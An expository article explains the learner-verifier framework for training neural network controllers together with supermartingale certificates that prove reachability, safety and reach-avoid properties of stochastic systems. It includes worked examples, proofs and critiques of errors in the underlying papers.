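# The learner-verifier framework for neural controllers and certificates of stochastic systems (Chatterjee, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, TACAS 2023)

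## The paper and the problem it addresses

A controller is a rule that takes the current state of a machine and returns its next action, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. Engineers can train a neural network to be a controller by reinforcement learning, in which the network improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. This works well on control problems with complicated dynamics, but a high average reward does not prove that a car will stay on the road, and nobody can prove it by inspecting the network's weights. *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to produce such a proof along with the controller, for systems that are partly random. The method trains two neural networks, the controller and a function called a certificate. If a computer verifies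 that the certificate has certain properties, then the controller does its job with at least a chosen probability.

Chatterjee and colleagues published the paper in April 2023 at TACAS, a conference on the formal verification of systems, in Paris. It is an invited survey with no experiments of its own, and it combines two earlier papers by the same four people. In *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, a paper for the 2022 AAAI conference, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) took an existing controller and proved that it brings the system into a given region with probability 1 and keeps it there. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-Avoid Guarantees*, at AAAI a year later, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues also trained the controller, added a region the system must avoid, and made the required probability adjustable.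 Both papers list Lechner and Žikelić as equal contributors. The survey's author order is alphabetical, according to the publication list in Žikelić's doctoral thesis (2023), *Automated Verification and Control of Infinite State Stochastic Systems*, which Chatterjee supervised. The survey mainly organizes existing work, setting an older certificate for safety beside the two from the AAAI papers and treating all three with one training and checking procedure.

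### The model and its assumptions

Time runs in steps, and one equation takes the system from each step to the next:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), ω(t))

Here x(t) is the state, a list of numbers that describes the system at time t. The action is u(t), and ω(t) is a random disturbance, drawn afresh at each step from a fixed probability distribution d. The policy π, or controller, computes the action from the state alone, so u(t) = π(x(t)). Together, f, π and d determine, for each starting state, a probability distribution over trajectories, the infinite sequences of states that may follow.

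Lane keeping is the standard illustration. The version here is far simpler than anything in the papers. Let x be a car's position in metres relative to the centre of its lane, negative on the left and positive on the right. At each time step, steering shifts the car by u, and a gust of wind shifts it by 0.2 to the left or right with equal chance, so x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + ω(t). A policy that steers the car halfway back to the centre, u = −x/2, gives x(t+1) = x(t)/2 + ω(t).

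A more serious example, which serves as a test system in both AAAI papers, is a pendulum that the controller has to balance upright. The state has two components, the angle x₁ from the vertical and the angular velocity x₂. With the constants that Lechner and colleagues chose, the equations come to

x₂(t+1) = 0.9·x₂(t) + 0.75·sin x₁(t) + 8·u(t) + 0.002·ω₁(t)

x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) + 0.05·x₂(t+1) + 0.005·ω₂(t)

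The factor 0.9 represents friction, and the sine term represents gravity, which tips the pendulum further over. The torque u and each disturbance stay between −1 and 1, and disturbances near zero are most likely.

Proving anything about such a system requires some regularity, which the survey's assumptions provide. The state space X, the set of all states under consideration, must be compact. For lists of numbers, this means closed and bounded, like a box that includes its edges. A finite grid can then cover X, so that every state lies within a chosen distance of some grid point.

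The dynamics f must be Lipschitz continuous, which means there is a constant L such that moving the input by a distance r moves the output by at most L·r. The car's policy −x/2 has the constant 1/2, so moving the car by 10 centimetres changes the steering correction by 5. Because of this limit, a check at one grid point also covers all the states around it, provided the check leaves enough margin. The user must supply the constant for f, and an underestimate would invalidate the proof. The procedure computes the constants for the two networks from their weights. Chatterjee and colleagues infer that these constants exist from the networks' continuity on a compact set. That does not follow in general (the square root is continuous between 0 and 1 but infinitely steep at 0), though networks built from the usual kinds of unit are Lipschitz anyway.

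The distribution d must be known, and the components of the disturbance must be independent. Independence makes sampling and computing bounds on expected values efficient. Disturbances of limited size would also suffice for computing the bounds. All the sets involved must be measurable so that probabilities are well defined, a technical condition met by any set an engineer is likely to write down.

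The survey also assumes that the system never leaves the box X, since it defines f as a function whose values lie in X. The pendulum's equations alone do not guarantee this. In the reach-avoid experiments, the box runs from −0.7 to 0.7 in both components. With no torque, a pendulum that leans by 0.5 and swings outward at 0.7 will have a velocity of about 0.99 one step later. Either the policy has to prevent the pendulum from leaving the box, or the modeller has to specify what happens at the edge.

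The procedure's proofs apply only to the model. The survey includes noise partly because control models fit data imperfectly, and a random term can represent the misfit. But d is then also an estimate, and a 95% guarantee for the wrong d may be worth rather less on the road.

### Three properties

The modeller marks out a set of starting states, a target set and an unsafe set that does not overlap the target, and picks a probability p. The survey covers three requirements, each of which must hold from every starting state:

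- Reachability: with probability at least p, the trajectory enters the target set at some time.
- Safety: with probability at least p, the trajectory never enters the unsafe set.
- Reach-avoidance: with probability at least p, the trajectory enters the target set without having entered the unsafe set first.

In the extended version of the reach-avoid paper, Žikelić and colleagues (2022) let both components of the pendulum's state start anywhere between −0.3 and 0.3 and set the target at −0.2 to 0.2. A state is unsafe if the pendulum leans by 0.6 or more to one side and is not swinging back.

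None of these definitions sets a time limit. This makes reachability easier to satisfy, since reaching the target after a billion steps still counts, but it makes safety much harder. If a controller had a one-in-a-million chance of entering danger at every step, independently of the past, it would stay safe for a million steps with a probability of about 37%, and forever with probability zero. A controller can satisfy a safety requirement with p > 0 over unlimited time only if its risk per step falls toward zero, for instance because the system settles in a region from which the noise cannot carry it into danger.

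Reach-avoidance differs slightly from the conjunction of the other two properties, although Chatterjee and colleagues describe it as that conjunction. It is weaker because a trajectory may enter the unsafe set after reaching the target. (This cannot happen in the stability paper, where Lechner and colleagues assume that the dynamics cannot carry the system out of the target region.) It is also stronger in one way, because p applies to reaching the target and staying safe together. A controller that reaches the target with probability 0.95 and stays safe with probability 0.95 may do both in only 90% of runs.

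### From Lyapunov functions to supermartingales

There are infinitely many trajectories, each infinitely long, so nobody can check them one by one. Instead, one can use a certificate, which is a function V that assigns a number to every state and satisfies conditions on single steps. A theorem shows that these conditions imply the property for whole trajectories.

The idea is old for systems without noise. A Lyapunov function, like the energy of a system with friction, falls at every step outside the target. It cannot fall forever, so the system ends up at the target. A barrier function is low on the starting states, high on the unsafe states, and never rises from one step to the next, so a trajectory that begins in a starting state cannot reach an unsafe one.

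Noise can break the Lyapunov condition, as the toy car shows. Without gusts, V(x) = |x| is a Lyapunov function, since the distance from the centre halves at every step. With gusts, a car that is 0.3 metres off centre will be either 0.05 or 0.35 metres off at the next step. In the second case V increases and the condition fails, even though the average of the two outcomes is only 0.2. Žikelić and colleagues make the general point that under random disturbances one usually cannot require a function to be guaranteed to decrease at every step, but can require it to decrease in expected value. Even if a Lyapunov or barrier function did exist for a noisy system, it would give only a yes, not a probability bound such as "at least 0.9".

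Close to the centre, even the average distance stops falling. From 0.1 metres away, the expected distance at the next step is 0.2 metres. The target therefore has to be a region rather than a single point. Lechner and colleagues saw the same effect in a trained policy, which brought a two-dimensional system to rest at one point only when they switched the noise off.

This situation can be described with a supermartingale, a random process whose expected next value, given everything so far, never exceeds its current value. The usual example is a gambler's money in a casino where every bet is fair or worse. Because the money does not rise on average, a gambler who starts with 1 coin and cannot go into debt has a probability of at most 1/10 of ever owning 10. The same reasoning applies to a certificate V that is never negative. If V is at most 1 wherever the system starts, at least 10 wherever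 it is unsafe, and does not rise on average, then the system stays safe forever with a probability of at least 0.9. This is how p enters the proof, and the certificates for the three properties are variations on this idea.

Most of these ingredients existed before the AAAI papers. Harold Kushner studied Lyapunov functions for random systems in the 1960s, and Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas published the stochastic version of barrier functions in 2007. Lechner and colleagues took their stability certificate from program analysis, where Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan introduced it in 2013 to prove that computer programs with random choices eventually stop. They preferred it to Kushner's functions because those must equal exactly zero throughout the target region, which is hard to achieve with a trained network.

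### What earlier methods left open

For a long time people designed certificates by hand. The main automatic method relies on sums of squares. A polynomial that is a sum of squares, such as x² − 2x + 2 = (x − 1)² + 1, can never be negative. The conditions on a certificate are inequalities, so one can move everything to one side, require the result to be a sum of squares, and use convex optimisation to find the coefficients. This requires the dynamics, the policy and the certificate all to be polynomials. The sine in the pendulum's dynamics is not a polynomial, and neither is a typical neural network. Lechner and colleagues also cite Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo, who showed in 2011 that even some simple stable systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function. Sums of squares are also criticised for scaling badly with the number of state variables. This is fair, but the same criticism applies to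 the learner-verifier framework, because the number of points in its grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

The other established approach replaces the system with a finite one. Lahijanian (2013), in *Formal verification and control of discrete-time stochastic systems*, describes how to build a finite Markov model (states with probabilities for moving between them) that approximates the original, translate the requirement into terms of that model, and compute the policy that satisfies it with the highest probability. This approach can handle many kinds of dynamics. But Žikelić and colleagues explain that each time step adds some approximation error, so a longer run needs a larger model, and most such methods therefore work only up to a fixed time limit.

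The survey slightly overstates the contrast between abstraction, which it describes as limited to finite time horizons, and the learner-verifier framework, which handles infinite ones. The reach-avoid paper mentions a 2022 abstraction method by Badings and colleagues that has no time limit, though it covers only linear systems and its guarantee holds with high confidence rather than with certainty. Since then, Badings (2025) has developed abstractions for models with continuous states and actions whose parameters are known only to lie within some set, and a Delft dissertation, *Safety verification of discrete-time stochastic systems*, has presented new algorithms for both finite abstractions and stochastic barrier functions.

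Reinforcement learning has its own safety methods, but their guarantees are weaker. One family limits the expected cost of a run, but a few runs can still be disastrous when the average is within the limit. Another, shielding, switches to a backup policy when the main one gets into danger. The shielding methods for non-linear noisy systems that Žikelić and colleagues discuss give a statistical guarantee at each state, and the errors add up over a long run. So in 2022 there was still no method for general non-linear dynamics and neural controllers that gave a proven probability over unlimited time.

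### Proposing and checking

The framework fills this gap with counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a scheme from program synthesis. A learner proposes a candidate from finitely many examples, and a verifier tries to prove that the candidate is correct everywhere. If the proof fails, the verifier returns the points where it failed as counterexamples, and the learner adds them to its examples and tries again. This suits neural networks, because training is good at finding plausible functions but doesn't prove that they are correct. The learner can be unreliable, because a candidate is accepted only if the verifier proves it correct.

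Others had already used the scheme for systems without noise. In 2018, Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause trained a neural Lyapunov function to satisfy the decrease condition at as many grid points as possible and then verified it. Chang, Roohi and Gao fed counterexamples back into training in their 2019 work on neural Lyapunov control, and Abate and colleagues did the same in 2021. Both later methods use an off-the-shelf solver for the check. Without noise, the next state is given by a known formula, so the solver can search for a state at which the certificate does not decrease.

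That method can't be used when the system has noise, because the solver would need a formula for the expected value of a neural network over all possible disturbances. Chatterjee and colleagues note that nobody knows how to compute such a formula, or whether one exists in general. Random sampling can estimate the expected value but cannot prove anything about it. The verifier for stochastic systems therefore uses guaranteed upper bounds on that value at the points of a grid.

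## Three certificates and why they are sound

A certificate always belongs to one particular policy, so this section takes the policy as fixed. V(x) is the value of the certificate at state x, and E[V(x′)] is its expected value at the next state, averaged over the disturbance. The survey covers the ranking supermartingale (RSM), the stochastic barrier function (SBF) and the reach-avoid supermartingale (RASM). All three are continuous functions that are never negative, and they must also meet these conditions:

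| | RSM | SBF | RASM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting states | none | V ≤ 1 | V ≤ 1 |
| Unsafe states | none | V ≥ 1/(1−p) | V ≥ 1/(1−p) |
| Expected decrease | E[V(x′)] ≤ V(x) − ε | E[V(x′)] ≤ V(x) | E[V(x′)] ≤ V(x) − ε |
| Where V must decrease | outside the target | where V ≤ 1/(1−p) | outside the target, where V ≤ 1/(1−p) |
| What follows | reaches the target with probability 1 | avoids the unsafe set with probability at least p | reaches the target, avoiding the unsafe set until then, with probability at least p |

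Here ε is a positive number, the same for every state. The threshold is 1/(1−p), which is 10 for p = 0.9, as for the gambler who starts with 1 coin and hopes for 10. The starting level of 1 is a convention, since only the ratio between the threshold and the starting level matters. The conditions on the expected change in V don't apply to an RSM or a RASM inside the target, because the task is already complete there. They also don't apply to an SBF or a RASM above the threshold, because the proof counts a trajectory as a failure once V gets that high.

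A RASM becomes an RSM if there is no unsafe set and p = 1. The threshold is then infinite, so V must decrease everywhere outside the target. The starting condition adds no restriction, because one can divide V by its largest value on the initial states. If there is no unsafe set and p is below 1, a RASM, unlike an RSM, can prove that a system reaches its target with probability at least, say, 0.9 even when some trajectories may never get there.

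A RASM without a target set becomes an SBF only if ε is also set to 0, as Žikelić and colleagues do. Chatterjee and colleagues keep ε positive and describe the result as an SBF with a stricter condition. No function can satisfy that condition, because a continuous function on a compact set has a minimum, and its expected value cannot fall below that minimum. The grid check has the same problem because it also requires a strict decrease.

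The definitions exclude p = 1 when there is an unsafe set, because the threshold 1/(1−p) would divide by zero. An infinite threshold would not help, because V would have to be infinite on the unsafe states, and a continuous real-valued function on a compact set is bounded. These certificates therefore cannot prove that a system avoids an unsafe set with probability exactly 1, even when it does.

### An example by hand

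The example here is the car from the previous section, with the same policy u = −0.5x but gentler gusts ω, spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1. The next position is x′ = 0.5x + ω. Positions run from −1 to 1. The car starts at most 0.25 from the centre, the target is every position within 0.2 of the centre, and a position is unsafe if it is 0.9 or more away.

The function V(x) = 4|x| is a RASM for this system. It is at most 1 on the starting states and at least 3.6 on the unsafe ones. Setting 1/(1−p) = 3.6 gives p = 1 − 1/3.6, or 72.2%. The expected decrease condition also holds. Outside the target, 0.5x is more than 0.1 away from zero, so no gust can carry the car across the centre, and the average distance at the next step is half the current one. V therefore falls on average from 4|x| to 2|x|. This is a drop of more than 0.4, because |x| is greater than 0.2, so ε = 0.4 works.

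Another candidate is V(x) = 16x². It is again at most 1 on the starting states, but at the edge of the unsafe states it is 16 × 0.81 = 12.96, which gives p = 1 − 1/12.96, or 92.3%. The average of ω² is 1/300, so the expected value of V at the next step is 4x² + 16/300. Outside the target, this is lower than 16x² by at least 0.426.

Neither function is an SBF, because both are zero at the centre, where any gust makes them rise. Flattening the first function inside the target solves this. The result, the larger of 4|x| and 0.8, never rises on average and proves safety with probability 72.2%.

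The true probability for this car is 1. The distance at the next step is at most 0.5|x| + 0.1, which is less than |x| everywhere outside the target, so the car cannot move outwards or get to 0.9 before it reaches the target. It also has at least a 7/8 chance of entering the target at each step, so it eventually does so with probability 1.

### Proof of the reach-avoid theorem

The proof starts from any state x₀ and defines a process X(t) that equals V(x(t)) until either the trajectory reaches the target or V reaches the threshold. If the trajectory reaches the target first, X(t) drops to 0 and stays there. If V reaches the threshold first, X(t) equals 1/(1−p) from then on.

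This stopped process is a supermartingale. Before it stops, the expected decrease condition ensures that V falls by at least ε on average. The modification can only lower the next value, because V is always at least 0, and is at least 1/(1−p) at a state where it has reached the threshold. After stopping, the process is constant.

The next ingredient is the maximal inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939. For a supermartingale that is never negative and any positive number λ,

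P(X ever reaches λ) ≤ E[X(0)]/λ.

To see why, suppose the gambler from the previous section leaves the casino as soon as he has λ coins. After n rounds, his expected money is at most what he started with. He has at least λ coins if he has left by then, and at least zero otherwise. So λ times the probability that he has left by then is at most his starting money. This holds for every n, so it also holds for the probability that he ever leaves.

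With λ = 1/(1−p) and V(x₀) ≤ 1, the probability that V ever reaches λ is at most 1−p. V is at least λ in every unsafe state, so the probability that the system enters the unsafe set before the target is also at most 1−p, which is all that safety requires. The argument uses only the fact that V does not rise on average, so an SBF can have ε = 0.

Reaching the target requires more. By Doob's convergence theorem, a non-negative supermartingale converges to a finite value with probability 1, but that value could be any non-negative number. For example, V is constant for a car parked outside the target. The car satisfies the decrease condition with ε = 0 and stays safe if it is parked in a safe place, but it never reaches the target.

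A positive ε rules this out. Let T be the step at which the process stops, and suppose it has not stopped yet. Each further step then lowers its expected value by at least ε. Adding up these decreases over n steps gives

E[X(n)] ≤ V(x₀) − ε·[P(T > 0) + P(T > 1) + … + P(T > n−1)].

The left side cannot be negative, so the sum in brackets is at most V(x₀)/ε for every n. As n grows, that sum approaches the expected stopping time E[T], so E[T] is finite and the process stops with probability 1. It stops at the threshold with probability at most 1−p, so it stops at the target with probability at least p, which proves the theorem.

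Both the survey and the reach-avoid paper use Doob's theorem, but the summation is enough without it. The appendix to the reach-avoid paper omits the division by ε in the bound on E[T], which is harmless because the proof only needs the bound to be finite. The value of ε must be the same for all states. For example, if a car without gusts halves its distance to the centre at every step, and the target is the centre itself, |x| falls at every step, but by ever smaller amounts, and the car never arrives.

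### How much the certified probability can miss

The maximal inequality has to hold even for the worst process consistent with the averages. One such process starts at 1 and jumps to 3.6 with probability 1/3.6, or to 0 otherwise. Its average stays at 1, but it fails 27.8% of the time. The car cannot make such a jump, but the conditions on V = 4|x| do not rule it out. A low certified probability may therefore come from a poor certificate rather than a poor controller.

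For this car, higher powers of 4|x| certify higher probabilities. The tenth power is also a RASM, and its value at the unsafe edge is about 366,000, so it certifies a probability of 99.9997%. But it is much steeper, and a steeper certificate needs a finer grid for the check. Its slope at x = 1 is more than 10 million, compared with 32 for 16x² and 4 for 4|x|.

The guarantee also depends on the starting point x₀, because the proof bounds the probability of failure by (1−p)·V(x₀), which is less than 1−p when V(x₀) is below 1. With V = 16x², a car that starts 0.22 from the centre is certified, without extra work, to avoid failure with probability at least 94.0%.

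### How long it takes

The summation also bounds the time to reach the target. For an RSM, Lechner and colleagues prove that the expected number of steps is at most V(x₀)/ε. They point out that Kushner's stochastic Lyapunov functions, which lack a fixed ε, provide no such bound. They also note that it is not enough for a policy to bring a speeding car back under the limit eventually.

Both certificates for the hand-worked car are also RSMs. From 0.25 away, 4|x| bounds the average time by 1/0.4 = 2.5 steps, and 16x² bounds it by about 2.3. The true average is about 1.1. The tenth power gives a bound of about 10 steps because its ε is just under 0.1, so the certificate with the best probability has the worst time bound. For any RASM, V(x₀)/ε bounds the time until the trajectory reaches either the target or the threshold, so it does not bound how long a failed trajectory might take to recover.

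Lechner and colleagues also bound the chance of a long delay. The probability that the system takes at least t steps is at most V(x₀)/(εt), which follows directly from the bound on the average. Systems that move only a limited distance in each step have a second bound that shrinks exponentially:

P(T ≥ t) ≤ A·exp(−tε²/(2(c+ε)²)), where A = exp(εV(x₀)/(c+ε)²).

The paper defines c as the largest distance the state can move in one step. But the bound relies on Azuma's inequality, which requires a limit on how much V can change in one step, so c should be that distance multiplied by the Lipschitz constant of V. For the car with V = 4|x|, V changes by at most 0.9 per step, and the exponential bound is better only after about 80 steps.

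### Staying in the target

An RSM proves that a system reaches the target but not that it stays there. Stability requires both, so the 2022 AAAI paper assumes that the system cannot leave the target region. Lechner and colleagues consider this realistic because systems tend to move little near their stable points, and they note that work on systems without noise makes a similar assumption.

The car in the hand-worked example just satisfies this assumption. From anywhere within 0.2 of the centre, its next position is at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 from the centre. If the gusts went up to 0.12, the car could end up 0.22 from the centre, and the assumption would fail.

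Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, a follow-up that includes all four authors of the AAAI paper, object that the assumption takes too much for granted. For a pendulum, it amounts to supposing that something already keeps the pendulum upright once it gets there. Without the assumption, an RSM allows the system to leave the region and come back infinitely often. They propose a stronger certificate, the stabilizing RSM (sRSM). Let Δ be the largest distance the system can move in one step and L the Lipschitz constant of V. For some positive numbers ε, M and δ, an sRSM must satisfy three conditions:

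- V is never negative.
- Wherever V ≥ M, its expected value falls by at least ε.
- Outside the region, V ≥ M + LΔ + δ.

The states with V ≤ M form a core inside the region. By the RSM argument, the system reaches this core from any state with probability 1. When it steps out of the core, V is at most M + LΔ, so V must rise by at least another δ, despite decreasing on average, for the system to leave the region. The maximal inequality bounds the probability of this by q = (M + LΔ)/(M + LΔ + δ), which is less than 1. Ansaripour and colleagues conclude that the system leaves the region N times with probability at most q^N. This bound shrinks to zero as N grows, so the system would eventually stay in the region forever.

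This conclusion does not follow, because q bounds only the chance that the system leaves the region on a single trip out of the core. If the system returns to the core instead, it can make another trip, and there is no limit on the number of trips.

A counterexample shows that the theorem is false as stated. Let a system move along the interval from 0 to 10. At each step it goes down by 1 with probability 0.7 and up by 1 with probability 0.3, except that a step that would pass an end of the interval stops at that end. Let the region be all states below 3, and take V(x) = x, M = 1, δ = 1 and ε = 0.4. Both L and Δ are 1, and all three conditions hold. But from any state, the system moves up four times in a row with probability 0.0081, which takes it to 4 or higher. With probability 1 this happens infinitely often, so the system never settles in the region.

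The paper's bound on the expected number of steps spent outside the region depends on the same argument. In this example, the bound for a start at 0 is 20 steps, but the true expected number is infinite.

An sRSM still proves that the system returns to the core with probability 1 every time it leaves, but it does not by itself prove that the system eventually stays there. Ansaripour and colleagues trained policies with such certificates for the pendulum in 44 minutes and for a two-dimensional system in 61 minutes.

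An older certificate avoids the problem. Chakarov, Voronin and Sankaranarayanan, working on probabilistic programs in 2016, required that, on average, V fall by a fixed amount ε at each step outside the region and not rise inside it. Each step outside uses up part of the initial value V(x₀), so the expected number of such steps over the whole trajectory is at most V(x₀)/ε. The counterexample violates this condition at x = 0, where V can only rise. Ansaripour and colleagues rejected the older certificate because their verifier would have to confirm a strict decrease everywhere, which is impossible at the lowest point of V. A sound alternative is to prove that the system reaches, with probability 1, a smaller set inside the region that no disturbance can push it out of. The 2022 assumption must then be proved for that smaller set.

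## How the learner and the verifier work

The loop between learner and verifier can produce any of the three certificates, but the version described here searches for a RASM. Chatterjee and colleagues describe three uses for the loop. An engineer can learn a policy from scratch, verify an existing policy by freezing its weights and training only the certificate, or repair a policy that breaks the requirement by starting from its weights and letting them change.

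### Preparing the policy and the grid

Training the policy and certificate networks together can be unstable, because every change to the policy also changes the conditions that the certificate has to meet. The procedure therefore starts with a policy that already works reasonably well, trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each update small. The reward at each time step is 1 in the target, −1 in the unsafe set and 0 elsewhere. Žikelić and colleagues collected 30 simulated runs per round of PPO. They added random noise to the actions to make the policy explore, and reduced the noise's standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.05 over 50 rounds.

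The procedure then lays a rectangular grid over the state space, fine enough that every state is within a distance τ, called the mesh, of some grid point. The distance between two states is the sum of the absolute differences in their components. The learner's first training examples are the grid points in the starting set, those in the unsafe set and those outside the target.

### What the learner minimizes

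The learner adjusts the weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces a number called the loss. Three terms of the loss correspond to conditions that V might break:

- Starting states: the largest amount by which V exceeds 1 at a training point.
- Unsafe states: the largest amount by which V falls short of 1/(1−p) at a training point.
- Expected decrease: the average, over the training points x outside the target, of max{m(x) − V(x) + τK, 0}. Here m(x) is the mean of V over N simulated next states, and τK is a safety margin.

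Non-negativity needs no loss term because the certificate network ends with the softplus function, log(1 + eᶻ), whose output is always positive. Lechner and colleagues did not use softplus in the stability paper. An RSM only has to decrease, so they could add a constant to V afterwards to make it non-negative.

Even a valid certificate can have a positive loss because of the margin τK. In the car example worked by hand, V = 4|x| and K is 10, as calculated below. At x = 0.2, V is 0.8 and its expected next value is 0.4. With τ = 0.05 the margin is 0.5, so this point adds about 0.4 − 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.1 to the sum. Lechner and colleagues set τ at least ten times higher in the loss than in the verifier, to train for a larger decrease than the verifier required. The difference allowed for numerical problems and for the verifier's overestimate of the expected value.

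A fourth term penalizes steep networks, since they require a finer grid. A network's exact Lipschitz constant is too hard to compute, but multiplying the constants of its layers gives an upper bound. For the distance used here, a layer's constant is the largest column sum of the absolute values of its weights. In the survey's version, the penalty on V is zero as long as τK stays below a chosen number δ. The stability paper reverses the subtraction in this formula, which would penalize flat certificates, but its theorem about the loss holds only with the survey's order.

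Žikelić and colleagues also added a term that pushes the lowest point of V into the target, because they found this sometimes kept the policy from drifting away from its task. The loss contains no reward, and Lechner and colleagues point out that a policy trained this way becomes stable without being optimized to perform well in other respects.

A loss of zero does not prove that a certificate is valid, and sampling error can make the loss positive even for a certificate that passes every check. Žikelić and colleagues prove that this error disappears as the number of samples N grows, provided the networks' Lipschitz constants are also small enough to avoid the penalty. Their theorem assumes a valid certificate, so it does not show that training will find one.

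### From grid points to every state

To cover the states between grid points, the verifier demands more decrease than the definition of a RASM does. At each relevant grid point x̃, it checks that

E[V(x̃′)] < V(x̃) − τK, where K = L_V·(L_f·(L_π + 1) + 1).

L_f, L_π and L_V are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics, the policy and the certificate. K comes from comparing x̃ with any state x at most τ away when the same disturbance acts on both.

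1. The policy's actions at x and x̃ differ by at most L_π·τ. State and action together therefore differ by at most (L_π + 1)·τ.
2. The dynamics can multiply this difference by at most L_f, so the next states differ by at most L_f·(L_π + 1)·τ.
3. The values of V at the next states differ by at most L_V·L_f·(L_π + 1)·τ. This is true for every disturbance, so it is also true of the expected values.
4. V can be lower at x than at x̃, but by no more than L_V·τ.

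The expected next value may thus be higher at x than at x̃, and the current value may be lower. Together these two errors come to at most τK, which gives

V(x) − E[V(x′)] ≥ V(x̃) − E[V(x̃′)] − τK.

If the check succeeds, the right-hand side is positive at every grid point involved. There are finitely many of these points, so the smallest value is also positive and serves as the ε in the RASM definition.

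The verifier needs to check the corners of every grid cell that contains a non-target state and on which V may be below 1/(1−p). Some of these corners can lie inside the target. The pseudocode in the reach-avoid paper ignores failures at corners inside the target and at corners where V has reached the threshold. The proof relies on the check at those corners, because the grid point nearest to a state just outside the target may be just inside it. The survey includes them in its description of the check.

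### The grid for the hand-worked car

The car follows x′ = x + u + ω with u = −0.5x. Here L_f = 1 and L_π = 0.5, so K = L_V·(1.5 + 1) = 2.5·L_V. The two certificates from the previous section need very different grids:

| Certificate | Certified probability | L_V | K | Smallest expected decrease | Mesh must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4\|x\| | 72.2% | 4 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 16x² | 92.3% | 32 | 80 | 0.427 | 0.0053 |

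The higher probability requires a grid 7.5 times finer, with 134 evenly spaced points instead of 20 between the edge of the target and the edge of the unsafe set, on both sides of the lane.

Some of this work is unavoidable with a single K for the whole state space. V has to rise from at most 1 to at least 1/(1−p) over the 0.65 metres between the starting and unsafe states, so a higher p forces a steeper V. V is never negative and is at most 1 in the starting set, so from a grid point there it can fall by at most 1. The margin τK must therefore be below 1. For this car, any certificate requires τ below 0.029 for p = 0.9 and below 0.0027 for p = 0.99.

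The rest comes from overestimating K. The steering halves the distance between two nearby cars in one step, but the factor L_f·(L_π + 1) = 1.5 allows for that distance to grow by 50%, because the formula doesn't account for how the policy's response offsets the difference in position. With the true factor of 0.5, K for 4|x| would be 6, and any mesh below 0.067 would be fine enough.

*Learning-Based Verification of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Policies* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) reduces a different part of the overestimate by replacing V(x̃) − L_V·τ with a direct lower bound on V over the surrounding cell. For 16x², whose slope is 32 at the edge of the lane but 6.4 at the edge of the target, an exact lower bound would raise the permitted mesh from 0.0053 to about 0.0079. It would not change the permitted mesh for 4|x|, which has the same slope everywhere outside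 the target.

### Interval arithmetic

The conditions on the starting and unsafe states involve only V itself, so the verifier can check whole cells instead of points. It uses interval arithmetic to compute a range guaranteed to contain every possible output of the network for the inputs in a cell. At each layer, it combines the lowest and highest possible inputs to find the lowest and highest possible results.

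The function 4|x| is a small network that adds two rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero: 4|x| = ReLU(4x) + ReLU(−4x). For x between 0.2 and 0.3, the first unit ranges from 0.8 to 1.2 and the second is zero, so the computed range of 0.8 to 1.2 is exact. For x between −0.1 and 0.1, each unit ranges from 0 to 0.4, and interval arithmetic adds these ranges to get 0 to 0.8. The true maximum is 0.4, because the two units are never positive at once. Such errors are safe because the computed range still contains every true value, and smaller cells reduce them.

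V must be at most 1 on every cell that overlaps the starting set and at least 1/(1−p) on every cell that overlaps the unsafe set. The car's certificate 4|x| narrowly fails the first condition, because it equals 1 at the edge of the starting set and so exceeds 1 in the outer part of any cell that straddles that edge. Scaling V down slightly fixes this but lowers the probability that can be certified. With cells 0.001 wide near the edges of the starting and unsafe sets, the verifier could certify about 72.1% instead of 72.2%.

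### Bounding the expected value

Checking the decrease condition also requires an upper bound on E[V(x̃′)]. The verifier divides the possible disturbances into cells and uses interval arithmetic to bound V at the next state for each cell. It then multiplies each bound by the probability of its cell and adds the results.

At x̃ = 0.2, the car's next position is spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, so 4|x′| ranges from 0 to 0.8 and averages 0.4. If the verifier splits the gusts into two equally likely halves, the upper bounds for the halves are 0.4 and 0.8, so its upper bound on the average is 0.6. With 20 equal cells, that bound falls to 0.42. The verifier can then prove a decrease of 0.38 instead of 0.4, so the mesh has to be below 0.038.

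Lechner and colleagues tested the method on the pendulum. At 100 random states, they compared the bound with the average of V over 1,000 simulated next states. A modest number of cells gave a tight bound, and finer partitions brought it closer to the sampled average.

However, the formula that Chatterjee and colleagues print multiplies each cell's bound by the volume of the largest cell instead of by a probability. The survey and the appendix to the reach-avoid paper repeat it. Volume is the right weight after the probability integral transform, which replaces each component of the noise with its cumulative probability. The transformed noise is spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, where volume and probability are the same. The transform also lets the method handle unbounded noise, but Chatterjee and colleagues wrongly state that bounded noise needs no such adjustment. Suppose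 V equals 1 everywhere and the noise lies in an interval of length 0.02. The expected value of V is 1, but the volumes of equal cells add up to 0.02, so the formula gives an upper bound of 0.02. A verifier that used this formula could accept a false certificate.

This appears to be a mistake in the text, not in the results. The main text of the reach-avoid paper describes multiplying each bound by its "probability weight", which is correct, and Badings and colleagues give the formula in that form. In the pendulum test, both noise components lie between −1 and 1, a square with an area of 4. Volume weights would have made the bound roughly four times too high, so it could not have approached the sampled averages, as it did. For this noise, the error would still be safe when V is non-negative, because the probability density never exceeds 1, so no cell's probability is greater than its area.

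### When a check fails

A check can fail because V breaks a condition, or only because the grid is too coarse to prove that the condition holds. For example, with a mesh of 0.04, the margin for V = 16x² is 3.2. Grid points more than about 0.52 from the centre pass, since V falls by more than 3.2 there. Points closer to the centre fail, even though V decreases at all of them outside the target.

The verifier can resolve this by splitting the failing cells into smaller ones. For the car, it would refine only the stretch between 0.2 and 0.52 on each side. If a point would fail even with τ = 0, refining the grid cannot help, and the verifier reports it as a counterexample. Žikelić and colleagues allowed one level of splitting within a check, and their algorithm also moves to a finer grid after each round.

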